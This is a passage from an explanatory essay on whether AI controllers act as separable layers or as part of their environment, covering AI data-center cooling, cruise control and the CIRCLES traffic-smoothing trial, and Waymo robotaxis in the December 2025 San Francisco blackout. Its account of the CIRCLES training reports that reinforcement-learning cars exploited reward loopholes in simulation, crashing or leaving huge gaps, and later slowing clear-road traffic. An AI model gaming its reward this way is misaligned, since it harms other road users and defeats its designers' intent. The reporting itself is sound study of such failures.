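Gao told Trellis, for *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, that the AI found some strategies engineers hadn't thought of, such as spreading the cooling over more equipment or reducing the water flow when they would normally have increased it. Fuenffinger was impressed that the AI used winter weather to make colder water than usual, which saved energy elsewhere. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," he said. Savings also rose over time in Luo and colleagues' experiment, though they list more data, software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons.

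Spreading the load is easy to understand after the fact. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed for

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

of the power. Gao's earlier paper had already used this law to explain why running more cooling towers saves energy. But the same advice can be wrong for chillers, which are inefficient at low load. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, two chillers used more energy than one when demand was about 200 tons of cooling and less when it was about 800. An operator who had learned only to spread the load would sometimes waste energy.

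Whether this counts as comprehension depends on whether the operators need to understand the plant or the controller. They came to understand the plant better, since they could explain why a strategy worked and keep using it with the AI off. They could not necessarily predict what the controller would do next or explain why it chose one setting over another. A practical test is whether they could write a strategy down as a rule and get the same savings. "Use more cooling towers" might pass. Rebalancing a dozen settings every five minutes probably wouldn't, since otherwise the operators would have been content with the recommendations.

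Luo and colleagues found a case in which a temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the pipe that the chiller fed. The limit of 45°F applied to the main sensor, so the AI saved energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor to match the main one, the same setting would send out water at 47°F until the software caught up. Correct maintenance would push the plant over its limit because the AI had adapted to the fault. Anyone who maintains that sensor therefore needs to know about the AI, as the environment view would predict.

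### AI cooling in 2025 and 2026

These results are now several years old. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centers for 2025 in *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, but this average can't show how much of the efficiency comes from AI or how many sites still use AI for cooling.

Meta, which has published more recently, has set the airflow in data centers since 2021 with AI trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, according to its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). In a pilot, fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4%. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centers. However, most of its newest AI sites cool their chips with liquid.

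The most detailed recent test took place at a commercial data center in China during 2024. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained their software on past operating data without a simulator. The owner first let it control only 4 of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, then 6, then all of them. Over 2,000 hours it made cooling 14 to 21% more efficient without breaking any safety limit. In one room, average power for the air units fell from about 24 kilowatts to 20, while the servers used around 550. (Those figures leave out the chillers and towers that supply the cold water.)

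Most operators are still unwilling to let AI control their equipment. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 31% said they would let a properly trained AI adjust equipment settings such as cooling targets within set ranges, down from 35% in 2025, but 71% would let it analyze sensor data and alarms. *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) lists the common objections, which include loss of control, no view of how the software decides and no accountability for the outcome. Smolaks still considers cooling one of the most promising uses of AI in data centers.

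Operators have a reasonable case for this reluctance. Donnellan and colleagues found that firms with AI experience are slow to publish results for fear of helping competitors. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are often hard to compare and may be a poor guide to what another site could expect. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to energy actually saved. At a site with the 2026 survey's average PUE of 1.52, the 15% cut in overhead that Google reported would save about 5% of the electricity, three times the share in the earlier example. But of the operators who had suffered a significant outage or worse in the past three years, 71% said the most damaging one had cost at least $100,000. Without evidence from other sites, a manager may reasonably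 accept a higher electricity bill rather than risk an outage.

### How far the layer view holds

Cooling is a strong case for the layer view because people have tried removing the AI. Google switched off its recommendations at a live site, and Luo and colleagues gave control back to the rules every other day. The buildings stayed cool but used more energy. The main reservation is that Trane had just tuned those rules. A fallback that nobody has adjusted for ten years might fit the plant badly, and the operators might be out of practice. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises this concern about operators' skills for AI in data centers generally.

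As with the thermostat, an engineer can forecast the servers' temperature without modeling the AI, but must model it to forecast which pumps will run tomorrow afternoon or how much power the cooling will draw from the grid.

The AI is contained well but unevenly. Software can guarantee that every chiller setting stays within its permitted range, but not that the water will stay below 45°F an hour later, because that depends on the weather, demand and the networks' forecasts. The local check, the monitoring and the automatic switch to backup rules therefore matter more than the AI's own allowance for uncertainty.

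The control-layer view is weakest at explaining adaptation. Engineers retuned the old rules, cleaned up sensor data and rewrote limits to suit the AI, and operators changed their habits after seeing what it did. Google planned to widen the AI's permitted range as the technology matured. A good record may well justify that, but it means the limits on the AI depend partly on how it has behaved. Someone who certified the installation in 2018 would need to reassess it after each change.

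Several features of cooling make this easier. Water and buildings change temperature slowly, so a decision every five minutes is fast enough, and a person often has time to step in. One owner can see all the equipment and decide who may change it. The plant has plenty of sensors, and its energy use is easy to measure. The AI mostly sets targets for ordinary controllers to reach, so the two don't make conflicting adjustments to the same valve, as the overcorrecting controllers did in the earlier example. The rules predate the AI, so the plant already had a way to run without it.

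Newer data centers may lose some of that slack. The most common server rack still draws 4 to 5 kilowatts, but 24% of operators in Donnellan and colleagues' survey have some racks that draw 30 kilowatts or more, up from 19% a year earlier. A 50-kilowatt rack gives off ten times as much heat as a 5-kilowatt one, so its temperature can climb much faster if the cooling stops. A fallback that takes several minutes to bring the plant under control could be fast enough for a 5-kilowatt rack but too slow for a 50-kilowatt one.

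## Automated cars and stop-and-go traffic

Google could see and adjust everything in its cooling plants, but no single owner can do that on a highway. Each driver controls one car, and a jam can form even if all of them drive sensibly. In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues at several Japanese universities published an experiment that produced such a jam. Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* describes how they put 22 cars on a circular single-lane track, 230 meters around, and had the drivers go at a steady 30 km/h.

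Traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then a wave developed in which some cars almost stopped while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch up with the car in front. The wave moved around the ring against the direction of travel. The jam came from small variations in speed that grew as the drivers reacted to one another. The ring had no junctions or merging lanes, which counts against some traffic engineers' argument that every jam can be traced to a bottleneck.

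### How a small slowdown grows

A line of cars is string stable if a change of speed shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. If the first car slows by 1 km/h and each car behind it has a gain of 1.1, meaning that it slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead, the twentieth car behind slows by $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ km/h. With a gain of 0.9, it slows by only $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ km/h. A passenger could hardly tell the two kinds of driving apart, because the first follower slows by 1.1 km/h in one case and 0.9 km/h in the other.

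The same arithmetic shows how one car could stop a wave. If 20 cars multiply a disturbance by 6.7, the next car has to pass on less than 15% of what reaches it to cancel their effect. It can do this by leaving a gap and driving at the average speed of the traffic. The gap shrinks when the car ahead brakes and opens again when it speeds up, so the cars behind barely notice. (Real gains depend on how sudden and how large the disturbance is, so these figures are only an illustration.)

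Engineers call a car plant stable if it settles at its proper distance behind a leader that drives steadily. A plant-stable car can still have a gain above 1. Plant stability is a reasonable acceptance test, but like the tests that the two overcorrecting controllers passed, it doesn't cover how several of the same device interact.

### Tests of commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. For the driver, it is close to a pure add-on. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving to find out how the system affects traffic. Each test car, under adaptive cruise control, followed a lead car that changed speed in set patterns.

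The manufacturers' software was a black box, so the team fitted a simple equation to each car's behavior. Leaving out the sensor delay that they also estimated, the car's acceleration is

$$\dot v = k_1\,(s - \eta - t_h v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v).$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the gap to the car ahead, $\eta$ is the gap at a standstill, and $t_h$ is the time gap that the system tries to keep. The number $k_1$ measures how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap, and $k_2$ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. Some algebra on this simplified equation shows that no disturbance grows from one car to the next if

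$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \ge 2.$$

One of the sedans, at its longest following distance, had $k_1 = 0.012$, $k_2 = 0.167$ and $t_h = 2.05$ seconds. The left side is then about 0.74, well below 2. To reach 2 with the same time gap, the car would have to respond nearly three times as strongly to speed differences, which would probably make the ride less comfortable. Gunter and colleagues included the delay in a fuller analysis and found all seven car models string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings.

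They then put seven identical cars in a line behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one before it, and the 6 mph dip grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car, reaching 25 mph at the last car. That car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over. The fitted equation had predicted a dip of only 21 mph.

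Human drivers also amplify waves, so cruise control that amplifies them doesn't necessarily make traffic worse. Gunter and colleagues did not compare the cars with human drivers and warned that the systems might still do better. For example, if human drivers have a gain of 1.1 and cruise control has a gain of 1.05, replacing half of a line of 20 drivers would cut the final dip from 6.7 km/h to 4.2 km/h, although every car would still amplify it. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, also found that a moderately long line of one luxury electric car model would damp some disturbances even though the model was string unstable.

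### One controlled car on a ring

If ordinary cruise control can amplify a wave, a different control rule might remove it. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the Japanese experiment on a 260-meter ring with 21 or 22 cars, one of which could control its own speed. The researchers told the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that they wouldn't smooth the wave themselves.

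In the first run, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. The team then switched on a controller that held a target speed unless safety required a lower one. They changed the target during the run.

| Controlled car | Spread of speeds, all cars (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel use, all cars (liters per 100 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver, wave present | 3.31 | 24.6 |
| Target 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 |
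| Target 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 |
| Target 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 |
| Target 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 |
| Target 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 |
| Human driver again | 1.44 | 17.4 |

At the best setting, one automated car out of 21 cut the spread of speeds by 81% and the ring's total fuel use by 43%, and traffic moved faster. But raising the car's target speed from 7.5 to 8.0 m/s, an increase of less than 2 km/h, brought a stop-and-go wave back, because the target was then faster than the traffic and the car had to keep braking. A wave also returned when the human driver took over again.

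None of this required AI, since the controller was a short set of rules. In a second run, a trained driver halved the spread of speeds by holding a steady speed on an observer's instructions. In the third run, a controller that calculated the average speed itself reduced the spread by 55%, though slightly fewer cars got around the ring per hour. The effect on traffic depends on how a car responds to the one ahead, regardless of whether a neural network, a formula or a person produces the response.

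### The CIRCLES trial near Nashville

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with about 100 controlled cars in the morning rush hour. Most were Nissan Rogues running software the team had trained with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-level design. A central server combined traffic data into target speeds for each stretch of road. The data were rough because they averaged all lanes over segments of 500 to 800 meters and arrived about three minutes late. In each car, a neural network used the target speeds and the car's own recent motion to choose the speed and following distance on the factory cruise control, which still operated the accelerator and brakes.

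The team trained the network in a one-lane simulator. A lead car replayed a real drive recorded on the same highway, and the controlled car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The team used a string-unstable model for these drivers so that stop-and-go waves would grow as they do on the road.

The first versions earned reward only for how much fuel the controlled car saved and how gently it accelerated. In simulation, cars crashed to avoid further penalties or left huge gaps. Even where a controlled car saved fuel, the traffic behind it did not. The third version's reward counted the fuel use of the controlled car and all 24 cars behind it. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy rose by 27% for the controlled car and 20% for the whole line. The team had also changed some inputs and made the software plan further ahead, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

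*Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that on a simulated ring road, a car trained on a "greedy" objective learned to damp stop-and-go waves as well as one trained to help all the traffic. This is probably because any wave the car lets through travels around the ring and reaches it again. On a highway, the wave moves on to other drivers and does not return, so designers have to include those drivers' interests in the reward.

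For the version used on the road, the reward at each moment was

$$r = 1 - c_1 a^2 - c_2\,(v - v_{\text{plan}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i - c_4 P.$$

The terms penalize the car's acceleration $a$, any difference between its speed $v$ and the server's target $v_{\text{plan}}$, and the average fuel use $E_i$ of the $n$ cars in the line. $P$ is 1 if the gap ahead is too small or too large and 0 otherwise, and the constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ weight the penalties. The reward still had a loophole. On a clear road, a network that did well in congestion raised fuel economy from 37 to 49 miles per gallon but slowed the traffic by 28%. The team therefore used that network only below 60 mph and trained a second one for higher speeds. In a simulated jam with 4% of the cars controlled, the final combination improved fuel economy by about 9%.

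### What the trial measured

The highway was unusually well equipped for such a test, with 276 cameras along 4.2 miles that recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Bad weather and server problems disrupted the week of testing. On Monday the cars ran factory cruise control, and on Tuesday the weather kept the main fleet off the road. On Wednesday more than 80 Nissans used the trained controller, but the server was down for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all because its database query had become too demanding. On Friday the full fleet of 100 cars ran with a repaired server.

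Jang and colleagues had no way to know what the traffic would have done without the controlled cars, and traffic differed too much from day to day for a simple comparison. They instead compared vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car. Those close behind varied less in speed and used less fuel on average than those farther back. On Friday, for slower traffic, the team also measured how widely combinations of speed and acceleration were scattered. Their measure was 10.2 within 300 meters of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 meters. (It scales with the square of the area that the points cover, so the area was about 16% smaller.)

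Damping would produce this pattern, but other factors could contribute to it. Vehicles close behind a controlled car drove more slowly, which can lower their fuel use at any given moment even if the waves don't change. Distance from a controlled car may also be correlated with lane or time of morning. The comparison between days is even weaker evidence. The article's text reports a smaller spread of speeds on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but the caption to Friday's chart describes a higher standard deviation.

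A single Toyota in the same trial gives a clearer picture of one wave. Its controller, described in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), was built from equations rather than learned. Speed variance was 52% lower in the 400 meters behind the Toyota than in the 1,400 meters ahead of it. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued through the same stretch. But the oscillations began to reappear about 600 meters behind the Toyota, and over the full 1,400 meters behind it the variance was 5% higher than ahead.

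String instability would produce this fading, because the human drivers behind the Toyota start amplifying small disturbances again. Hayat and colleagues expected 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles around each controlled car. If each driver amplified a disturbance by a factor of 1.1, 30 cars would multiply it by about 17, so a fleet this sparse may calm traffic on many short stretches of road but not along the whole highway.

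Publications since then have added more analysis than new traffic data. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), which summarizes a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtle and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the training article, also covers the 2022 trial. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) uses wave damping to test a controller that must cope with changes in the car's weight, engine and tire grip. In that test, one controlled car is third in line behind a replayed speed pattern.

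The effect of many automated cars on ordinary traffic is therefore much less certain than the effect of one on a ring. Monday's fleet of more than 80 Nissans on factory cruise control came closest to ordinary use, but it was a small share of the traffic and had no good baseline. Jang and colleagues also describe a simulation of a California freeway in which controlling 10% of the vehicles cut average fuel use by 25%, but those vehicles all ran software designed to damp waves. The trials don't show what happens when a third of the cars use commercial systems from competing manufacturers, each tuned for its own customers.

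### The four questions, for the driver and for the road

The four questions have different answers depending on whether the controlled system is one car or the traffic.

| Question | One car | The traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The driver takes over | Traffic still moves, but waves can return |
| Prediction | The driver can expect a steady distance without knowing the software | An engineer needs to know how each system responds to the car ahead |
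| Containment | Speed limits and factory safety functions protect the occupants | A slowdown can grow while every car stays within its limits |
| Adaptation | The driver gets used to a different gap | Drivers behind change speed at once, and others may move into the gap |

Removing the device from one car is easy, but the driver may have to take over at a bad moment. In the eight-car test, the driver who had to take over was at the end of the line, where the slowdown was largest. This fallback also requires someone in the driver's seat, which the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco in December 2025 did not have.

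Predicting instability requires less knowledge of the cars' software than the environment view might suggest. Gunter and colleagues did it with five fitted numbers per car, without seeing the manufacturers' code. A traffic engineer has to include automated cars in a model of the road, but can treat each one as a rule for following another car.

The two columns differ most on containment. After drivers complained, the Nashville team kept each new speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, and always between 20 and 73 mph. These limits are sensible for the people in the car, but they easily allow a 6 mph slowdown, which was enough to start a 25 mph slowdown in the cruise-control test.

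Some failures can also prolong themselves by changing the car's position in traffic. Hayat and colleagues describe how the Toyota's front sensor could lose the car ahead on a curve or slope. The controller might then keep using the last speed it had measured, drive more slowly than the traffic and fall too far behind for the sensor to find the car again. The team made the software gradually increase its estimate of the gap whenever the signal was missing, so that the Toyota would speed up and catch up.

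Vehicles behind the Toyota closely matched its steadier speed without any instruction. A week is too short for habits to change, though, so there is little evidence on how drivers would adapt. They could learn that certain cars leave room ahead and start cutting in front of them more often. Close cut-ins sometimes switched off the Toyota's controller, so enough of them would weaken the damping.

### Who could oversee the waves

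A driver can't see most of what happens behind the car. A manufacturer can test its own models but not every mix of vehicles on the road. A highway authority with cameras can see stop-and-go waves but can't change the cars' software. In Nashville, one consortium had both the cameras and the cars' controllers, but only for a few mornings.

*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) distinguishes "vehicle control influencing traffic", in which an automated car responds only to vehicles ahead, from "traffic control", in which it also responds to those behind. The Nashville cars fell between the two. Their training counted the fuel use of the cars behind, but on the road the network received no measurements of those cars, so it could not adjust if they responded differently from the simulated drivers.

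Another option is for the public authority that runs the road to control the AI and use it to set speed limits. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) compares variable speed limits with driving that absorbs jams, and cites a 2024 field deployment in which reinforcement learning set the limits. These limits work only if drivers obey them.

Buyers would have some reason to pay for the system, even though most of the total fuel saving would go to other people. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the CIRCLES team, said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that the benefits "apply to all vehicles on the road, not just the automated vehicles". In the simulations that succeeded, the controlled car cut its own fuel use by at least as large a percentage as the whole line of cars did.

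A regulator could also limit each car's gain to 1, so that no car passes on a larger slowdown than it receives. A line of such cars could not amplify a slowdown, whatever their order or manufacturer, because multiplying numbers no greater than 1 never gives more than 1. An inspector could check the limit with a lead car and one follower, much as Gunter and colleagues did. The jam is a property of the whole line, as the environment view holds, but in this case a test of one car can help prevent it if the test measures how the car responds to speed changes ahead. The guarantee would not cover human drivers or lane changes, and a software update that altered the response would require a new test.

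## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A robotaxi has no driver, so when it gets into difficulty, people usually have to help it remotely. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections.

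### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The most detailed accounts are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in driverless cars. Waymo (2026) gave the company's side, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gave the city's. Together they produce this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
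| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests from cars for remote help climb well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of the crews |
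| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about that car |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of those stops, and people had to retrieve the cars after the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", but that figure counts stops, about two per car, and some were ordinary waits in traffic. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, reported that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

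The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked Muni, the city's transit service, delaying one Muni vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent over two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

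These numbers are rough. SFMTA acknowledged that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the outage, and that staff busy with the emergency probably left many incidents unrecorded. The city has records of first responders moving cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

### How a safety check became a queue

Waymo programs its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The assistant is a person who can advise the car but doesn't steer it. Waymo said it had adopted these checks out of caution when the service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion.

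An invented example shows how a check can work well for years and then fail like this. Suppose 300 cars share 10 remote assistants, who each take one minute per request and so can together answer 10 a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car sends a request every 75 minutes, which makes 4 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. In a citywide power cut, each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes. Now 15 requests arrive every minute, and the queue starts to grow by 5 cars a minute.

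The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If $W$ cars are waiting, requests and answers balance when

$$\frac{300 - W}{20} = 10,$$

which gives $W = 100$. The queue levels off only once a third of the fleet is standing in the road, with each car waiting about ten minutes for its answer.

More generally, with $N$ cars, $m$ answers a minute and $T$ minutes of driving between one car's requests, the number of cars waiting settles at

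$$W = N - mT$$

whenever that is above zero. Here $mT$ is 200, so a fleet of 200 could just about get through the same blackout. A fleet of 300 leaves 100 cars waiting, and a fleet of 600 leaves 400. A company could add cars for years without noticing that it had passed 200, since on ordinary evenings even 600 cars would send only 8 requests a minute.

A real jam can be worse than this because stopped cars cause more stops. If blocked lanes make each moving car send a request every 10 minutes instead of every 20, the number waiting in the fleet of 300 doubles to 200. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that clearing such a jam may require releasing certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car in isolation. He also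 speculates that poor sorting of requests could make the delays spiral.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote staff for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to KQED. That is about one person for every 43 cars, which is reasonable if the cars run into trouble at different times. Human taxi drivers may handle a dark intersection badly, but they don't have to wait for remote staff, so 800 of them can make decisions at once.

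### A wrong setting, or part of the streets

One reading is that the event was a fault in the settings and staffing of an add-on. Philip Koopman, an engineer specializing in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that it was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's remedies fit that diagnosis. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. An alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase, and the company says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. In the example, halving the requests or doubling the staff would eliminate the queue. This reading explains the jam at the signals well, and an update is the right response to the jam.

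The control-layer reading explains the timing less well. The cars needed more help because the traffic lights had failed, which was also when the city most needed clear streets. If the fleet is instead part of the environment, it has become part of how the streets work, and the two tend to fail together. SFMTA took this position when it argued that "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases" and asked for emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet. It also had an earlier example from June 2025, when dispatchers handling another emergency spent 38 minutes over five calls to Waymo's hotline without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

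If the trouble was a wrong setting, an update should end it. If the fleet is part of the streets, an update may fix how the cars handle dark signals, but the next citywide disturbance will expose another weakness. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. On 18 November, Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, described robotaxis causing jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

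Both events support the view that the fleet is part of the streets, though the flood is weaker evidence because deep water stops human drivers too. Neither event was a power cut, so they didn't test the fix for dark traffic signals.

### What regulators did in 2026

The state first had trouble finding out what had happened. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets and declined to give the number of stopped cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the figures three weeks later. In February the city still had no access to data on where the cars had stopped and for how long, which its emergency planners would need most.

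On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main ones. Companies must respond to first responders within 30 seconds. When emergency officials close off an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff and let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, where it operates, or the weather it operates in. Work on the rules began before the blackout. The legislature passed the underlying law in 2024, and the DMV published a draft that August.

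Under the new reporting rule, companies must report every "vehicle immobilization" and whether it involved several of their cars at once, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes in an intersection for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on doesn't count. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops in December ended with the car driving on. The CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event" is broad enough to include these stops, but Waymo treats its regular reports of such events as confidential.

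In August 2026 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California, after its staff asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco outage. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope because road safety is the DMV's job. But the DMV had approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. Neither that approval nor the CPUC's passenger-safety review required anyone to work out how many cars the remote staff could support in an outage.

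San Francisco can't regulate the cars. After the Fourth of July gridlock, its mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, but Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, attributes the ban mainly to cars entering construction zones.

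### Human oversight that needs the same power

Waymo had two main channels of human oversight that evening. Remote assistants answered requests from the cars, and hotline staff answered calls from the emergency services. Both channels became overloaded. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had slowed both the remote help and the hotline.

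Two safeguards are much weaker if one event can disable both. Suppose a city's traffic lights and a fleet's remote help each fail on one day in a thousand. They would both fail on one day in a million if the failures were independent, but on one day in a thousand if the same power cut caused both. A safety case that multiplied the two probabilities would then understate the risk by a factor of a thousand.

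The outage threatened other parts of the oversight too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Most cars eventually drove on, so a total loss of contact probably wasn't the main problem, but it could be in a longer outage. The facilities to which Waymo recalled its cars had also lost power.

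At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that some of the remote assistants work in the Philippines. Their distance may be an advantage, since a fire at a San Francisco substation can't cut their power, but it doesn't shorten the queue or repair a phone mast. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, called more usefully for the government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

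Part of Waymo's fix is to mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of human checks in conditions that used to trigger them. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often the human assistants told a car to stay put. If they nearly always told it to go, the checks added delay but little safety, and Waymo was right to reduce them.

Stopping contained the problem for each car but not for the street as a whole. A car that stops when its software is uncertain protects its passengers but can delay an ambulance. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state that a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for years that the definition should set a minimum standard, so that merely pausing in a live traffic lane wouldn't qualify.

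To predict the December jam, a traffic engineer would have needed to know how often the cars send requests and how many people answer them. These two figures are much simpler than the full software, and about as simple as the few numbers that described each car in the cruise-control tests. But KQED reported that Waymo could not say at the hearing how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges.

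People had already adapted to the fleet. By December 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. San Francisco's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained at the hearing that the city's crews had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFMTA wants companies to rehearse emergencies with the city, and legal scholars have proposed that regulators require simulations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

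How well withdrawing the taxis worked depended on when Waymo did it. On the night of the blackout, Waymo stopped taking passengers at 5:55 pm, but its cars were still on the streets, and the reports peaked afterward. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said the company didn't cancel trips at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. In November 2026, with more storms coming, Waymo acted earlier and paused all service in San Francisco from 4 am on the 23rd, *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported. Lurie thanked the company. An early pause works while residents have other ways to get around. But Muni and the regional rail system had also cut back their service on the night of the blackout, so in a city that relied heavily on robotaxis, an early pause could leave people stranded.

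## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in about 90 seconds. The official inquiry concerns conventional automatic controls, not machine learning. Many of these follow rules as short as "disconnect if the voltage goes above this value". Unlike the robotaxis in San Francisco, which ran complicated software from one company, Spain's grid had simple controllers with a great many owners. The blackout therefore tests whether engineers can treat even simple controllers as separable parts of a system.

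ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an Expert Panel of 49 people from grid operators and regulators. The Panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. The Panel's summary, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first from overvoltage, meaning voltage too high for the equipment. The Panel found no single cause.

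### Voltage, reactive power and oscillations

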